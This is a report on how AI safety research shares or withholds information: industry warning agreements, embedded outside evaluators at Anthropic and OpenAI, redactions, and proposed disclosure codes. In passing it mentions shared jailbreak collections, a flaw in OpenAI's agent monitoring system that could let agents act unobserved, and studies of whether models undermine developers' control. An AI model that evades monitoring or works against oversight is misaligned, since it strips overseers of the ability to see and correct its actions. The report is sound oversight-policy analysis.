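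There is less evidence on nationality and race. About 91 per cent of the people Bo and colleagues surveyed were in North America or Europe, but that partly reflects where the team recruited. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* reports that fewer than 5 per cent of employees at Microsoft, Google and Facebook were Black between 2018 and 2020. Those figures are old, and few of the employees worked on AI safety.

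### The argument over insularity

Transformer argues that a small, homogeneous community is doing much of society's preparation for advanced AI, and that its ideas aren't getting enough scrutiny. Its members often share friends and funders, so they can mistake agreement for truth. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, blamed a "misguided" surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability on enthusiasm at Anthropic and among grantmakers. This field tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers. Researchers who study language processing also complained that trainees in the field ignored the usual conferences and sometimes rediscovered existing methods.

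If they are right, insiders lose out too, because they miss results that outsiders published years ago, even though they hear one another's news early. Menzel's scientists often missed such results until a colleague told them. Two people in the field who were interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) shared the concern and said the field needed more contact with universities.

The magazine discloses a conflict of interest. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. This is not a reason to dismiss the criticism, because an editor who depended on that money might be expected to go easy on the field. But it shows how few sources of money there are, since even a critic of the field's insularity relies on one of its largest donors.

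Other critics infer far too much from personal ties. The Stanford Review, a student publication, alleged in 2026 that effective altruists had planned a campaign to win support for slowing AI development. Its case relied heavily on people's past employers, donations, forum accounts and relationships, and on how closely events followed one another. In a field this small, such ties would exist whether or not anyone had coordinated. They show that people could easily have talked, but not what they said.

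There is good evidence against the strongest version of the charge. Safety researchers post a great deal of work where anyone can read and criticise it, often sooner than academics in other fields would. They also run programmes for people with no reputation. An outsider can learn far more about AI safety online than a biologist outside the NIH groups could learn from their memos.

However, posting work publicly doesn't guarantee that anyone checks it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie alone classified the papers. A paper also can't cite a replication done after it is published, so the count shows only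 that independent checks before publication are uncommon.

### Where the older networks are a poor guide

Physicists who were left off the preprint lists could read the results later in a journal. A lab's employees may know about a safety problem that the company never intends to disclose, so outsiders may never learn of it. In this respect the labs resemble the codebreaking agencies more than the physicists, although departing staff take some of what they know with them.

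Outsiders also need access to models. The British laboratories Collins studied had to learn how to build a laser, but they could afford the parts. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer. Outsiders can test many finished models, but companies keep much to themselves, including records of how people use a model, reports of safety failures and the data used to adjust its behaviour, according to Strauss and colleagues. Without this information, a researcher may be unable to check a company's claim even if she has read every paper on it.

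Being an employee doesn't always solve this. Some lab staff told Transformer that they had little more access than academics. Employees of the same company are therefore sometimes divided into insiders and outsiders, and even those who hear all the informal news may be unable to run the relevant experiments.

Secrecy can also protect people. The public may gain a great deal if a lab doesn't publish a reliable way to make a model help with a weapon, whereas it gained nothing when physicists left a young colleague off a preprint list. Navaie accepts this and proposes four levels of disclosure, with a procedure for deciding disputes about dangerous information. A closed channel in AI safety may therefore be justified, but choosing its members by acquaintance is harder to justify, because having friends at a lab doesn't make a person more careful with dangerous information.

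The table compares the evidence on speed and exclusion in AI safety with the historical findings. It lists hearing early separately from working faster, and being held back separately from being left out unfairly, because the evidence for each is different.

| Claim | Historical finding | AI safety evidence | Strength of the AI safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders hear results earlier | Journal readers in psychology waited six to nine months; outside cryptographers took up to 16 years to match secret work | Public posts reach everyone at once; DeepMind delays some papers by six months; some lab results may never come out | Good for particular cases, but no typical figure |
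| Hearing earlier makes insiders work faster | Little direct evidence | Three labs lead in safety citations, but they also have more money and their own models | Very weak |
| Lack of access holds outsiders back | American biochemists cut off from German science published about a third less; little-known political scientists lost most from a cancelled conference | Outsiders lack models and company data that they need to check claims | Good that access is unequal; nobody has measured the lost work |
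| Networks exclude people for reasons unrelated to merit | Some rules barred women and Germans; women in economics had 14 per cent fewer co-authors | Acquaintance helps in hiring and existing members control entry to a leading forum; women are scarce, but MATS admitted them at about the rate they applied | Moderate for acquaintance; weak for unfair selection by sex, and weaker still for race and nationality |

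## Which remedies are being tried in AI safety, and what have they achieved?

Outside safety researchers lack access to unreleased models and internal records, which only the frontier labs can provide. In 2025 the largest companies agreed to share some safety information with one another, and in 2026 two of them began letting outside assessors work on their premises. Researchers have also proposed rules for what the field should disclose and ways to share drafts that are too risky to post publicly.

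### Warnings between companies

In March 2025, every member of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members can warn one another about flaws in their models, such as new ways of getting past safeguards, and about people trying to steal or tamper with a model. They can also report abilities that could cause great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but only members receive any of this information.

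By May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine things members may do with information they receive, such as testing models or improving safeguards, all meant to make AI safer or more secure. The Forum has published this list but not the information-sharing agreement, so outsiders can't check how members enforce it.

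The Forum argues that companies will share little if they fear lawsuits, regulatory penalties or losing ground to competitors. It also thinks a broader agreement would make useful warnings harder to pick out from unimportant information. Secrecy keeps working jailbreaks (methods of getting past a model's safeguards) away from people who would abuse them.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared safety procedures, collections of jailbreaks and information about security flaws, and that these had helped them improve their models. It gave no count of the warnings members exchanged and no example of a flaw that a company had fixed because of a warning. Members are evidently sharing information, but the only evidence that this works is their own account. The Forum has also used the shared information to write guidance and build test data on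 questions that can have both legitimate and harmful uses. It considers some of this material too sensitive to release.

The nearest precedent is the trading of know-how between steel minimills, which worked when a firm lost little by sharing. The Forum's limits on use should keep that loss small, because a company gives away little by sharing a jailbreak that the others may use only to repair their own models. But the steel engineers could share almost anything that wasn't vital to their employer, while the Forum covers only certain categories of information. A failed attempt to train a more honest model might not fit any of these categories, although hearing about it could save another company months of work.

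The agreement therefore gives six companies better access to one another's warnings but does little for anyone else. It does not cover xAI employees or university researchers. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies first, and is looking into sharing with governments.

In August 2025 two members, OpenAI and Anthropic, also published the results of running their own internal safety tests on each other's models. But the companies had already released those models, so they had fewer secrets to protect.

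### METR's team at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with staff-like access inside a frontier lab and agreed rights to publish. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on alignment.

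METR is in the top tier of three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval. In the middle and top tiers, Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. Evaluators can dispute a redaction in public, as long as they don't reveal what Anthropic removed.

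The day before the announcement, METR had published the terms it wanted from AI developers, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking a great deal of control over what evaluators could publish. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

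Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company couldn't make all its safety information public because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Companies also worry that evaluators will take secrets to a rival, or that somebody will steal them from the evaluators. The second worry has some basis, since METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, and had tried and failed to reach its internal data in May. METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

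Some critics thought the team was too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. METR had already faced this problem at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that during the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, the researchers had only six days on site and handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than people.

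Anthropic compared its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But unlike a bank, Anthropic chose its own examiner, METR. The company says evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially. METR relies on donations and takes no payment, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It also needs their continued cooperation, which might make it reluctant to judge them harshly.

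For publication, the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers is a closer precedent. But the cryptographers could refuse a change, whereas METR has to accept a redaction and can only complain.

### The November assessment

METR's most important report on Anthropic so far came from a separate project that began before the embedded scheme. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees.

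METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out a week after the work ended. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

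Readers could not have worked this out from public information. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi noted that the scores of unreleased models made it hard to maintain that there had been a single jump and otherwise steady progress, though someone who looked only at released models could still argue it. Good contacts hadn't been enough either, since by Zvi's account Ryan Greenblatt, one of the best-connected researchers outside the companies, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

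METR could also judge which inside information to trust. In informal Slack polls, employees rated themselves about 12 times as productive with Anthropic's best internal model as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave this very little weight, because people had answered without much thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. An outsider who heard the figure from a friend at Anthropic would have had no way to assess it.

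But Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

This matters because the evidence was mixed. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both unsure how to reconcile it, so another team might have interpreted it differently. METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgment far more than was ideal. Its right to disclose redactions lets readers know that they haven't seen everything, but it doesn't help them judge whether METR's conclusion is right. A second group with the same access could check that conclusion without Anthropic publishing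 anything more, although the public would have to trust that group too.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but it is also convenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and readers can't tell whether each redaction protected the public or the business.

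The access did lead to one important correction. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version, read by METR, in which the estimate was less definite. The central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

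In its companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement, so it evidently didn't use its redaction rights to remove every unwelcome finding. METR's reviews may also change what Anthropic publishes. In May, after reviewing an earlier risk report, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines described in METR's updated review.

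### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI first tried a smaller arrangement, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but staff accompanied them on site and their OpenAI devices stayed in the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents do a lot unobserved. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

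OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public on 22 October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what it had removed, though they expected more openness in future. The summary came out 72 days after the pilot ended, which is within Project Zero's 90-day deadline for software flaws, but Project Zero doesn't need the vendor's permission to publish. METR and Redwood had given up the right to publish without permission in return for access, which left OpenAI with less reason to hurry.

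The pilot probably made OpenAI's systems safer within weeks. It gave other safety researchers very little to build on, although publishing details of the weaknesses before OpenAI had fixed them would have been reckless.

### The agreements of November

The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* fell short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman had promised in September. Each of the four assessors is restricted to a limited subject, and most have limited time.

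Apollo Research has the fullest published terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control over them, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings, and Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions.

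A stricter rule covers conversations. As Zvi quotes the terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the records. If it had no access to them, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers about the refusal and how it limited the findings, but it couldn't report what the engineer had said. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake, but also from an accurate account that is hard to prove.

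If approached by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, Apollo's assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak had asked for clear rules, and this one is clear, but it gives such an employee no way to raise a concern without management knowing.

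The other assessors have narrower jobs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a smaller task than the broad survey it had proposed. Goodfire will use its tools for examining neural networks' internals mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Zvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also pointed out that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

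OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who runs the programme, said they were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, was not satisfied and said it was important to interview employees because they "help you find your blind spots". Mother Jones also complained that OpenAI had the final say on much of what assessors could investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the complaint.

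Like the visitors to Collins's laser laboratories, assessors may miss something important because they don't know to ask about it. The assessors' position is worse, because a physicist found out he had missed something when his laser didn't work, while an assessor may write a reassuring report and never learn of the mistake.

The schemes at both companies have so far given access mainly to people who already had some. METR, Apollo and Redwood were also the outside reviewers of OpenAI's draft on accidental grading. They are obvious choices because few other groups have the expertise, but a capable university researcher without such contacts gains only what the assessors are allowed to publish. After the agreements, OpenAI also released data to everyone, not just assessors, on its models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) over time, which Zvi called an excellent sign.

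### Rules for disclosure and private drafts

Navaie's proposed code for AI safety research would affect many more people if it were adopted. It has eight principles and a scoring system that conferences, funders or labs could apply to a paper. The aim is to leave a record that independent reviewers can inspect and challenge, even when some details are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. Navaie doesn't claim that a good score would show an AI system is safe.

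A trial on eight papers suggested that people can apply the scoring system fairly consistently, with a kappa of 0.79 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). In Navaie's separate look at ten papers, nine discussed their limitations seriously but only one met the standard for openness, which suggests that the code would change openness most.

The closest precedent is the Corson panel's advice on keeping secrecy narrow. President Reagan could turn much of that advice into policy for federally funded work, but nobody has comparable authority over what a frontier lab publishes about its own models. Navaie recognises that a lab that adopted the code alone would take on burdens its competitors avoided, so conferences or funders would probably have to act first. They have little influence over a company that doesn't need their money and can post its results on its own website.

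The proposal for sharing private drafts is older, and the field still has no agreed solution. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* suggested a hub that would have worked a little like the NIH's Information Exchange Groups, but without their printing costs. The hub would have relied on people who knew enough to spot a useful connection and were discreet enough to be trusted with the drafts, and such people are scarce. The author concluded that the hub might need to pay them, and they would then have less time for research.

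Legal problems could make it harder to find people to read private drafts. According to the post, a company might treat anyone who had read a competitor's private work as "tainted" and avoid involving them in its own research. Another participant in the discussion proposed one shared space where all members could read everything. No one would have to match drafts with readers, but a single careless or dishonest member could leak the whole collection.

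A more modest suggestion in the same discussion, close to one of Menzel's, was a register of people who know the field and are willing to answer questions. Newcomers could use it to find someone to ask, and nobody would have to share a draft. But the independent researcher with a dangerous training trick would still have to decide how much to tell a stranger on the list.
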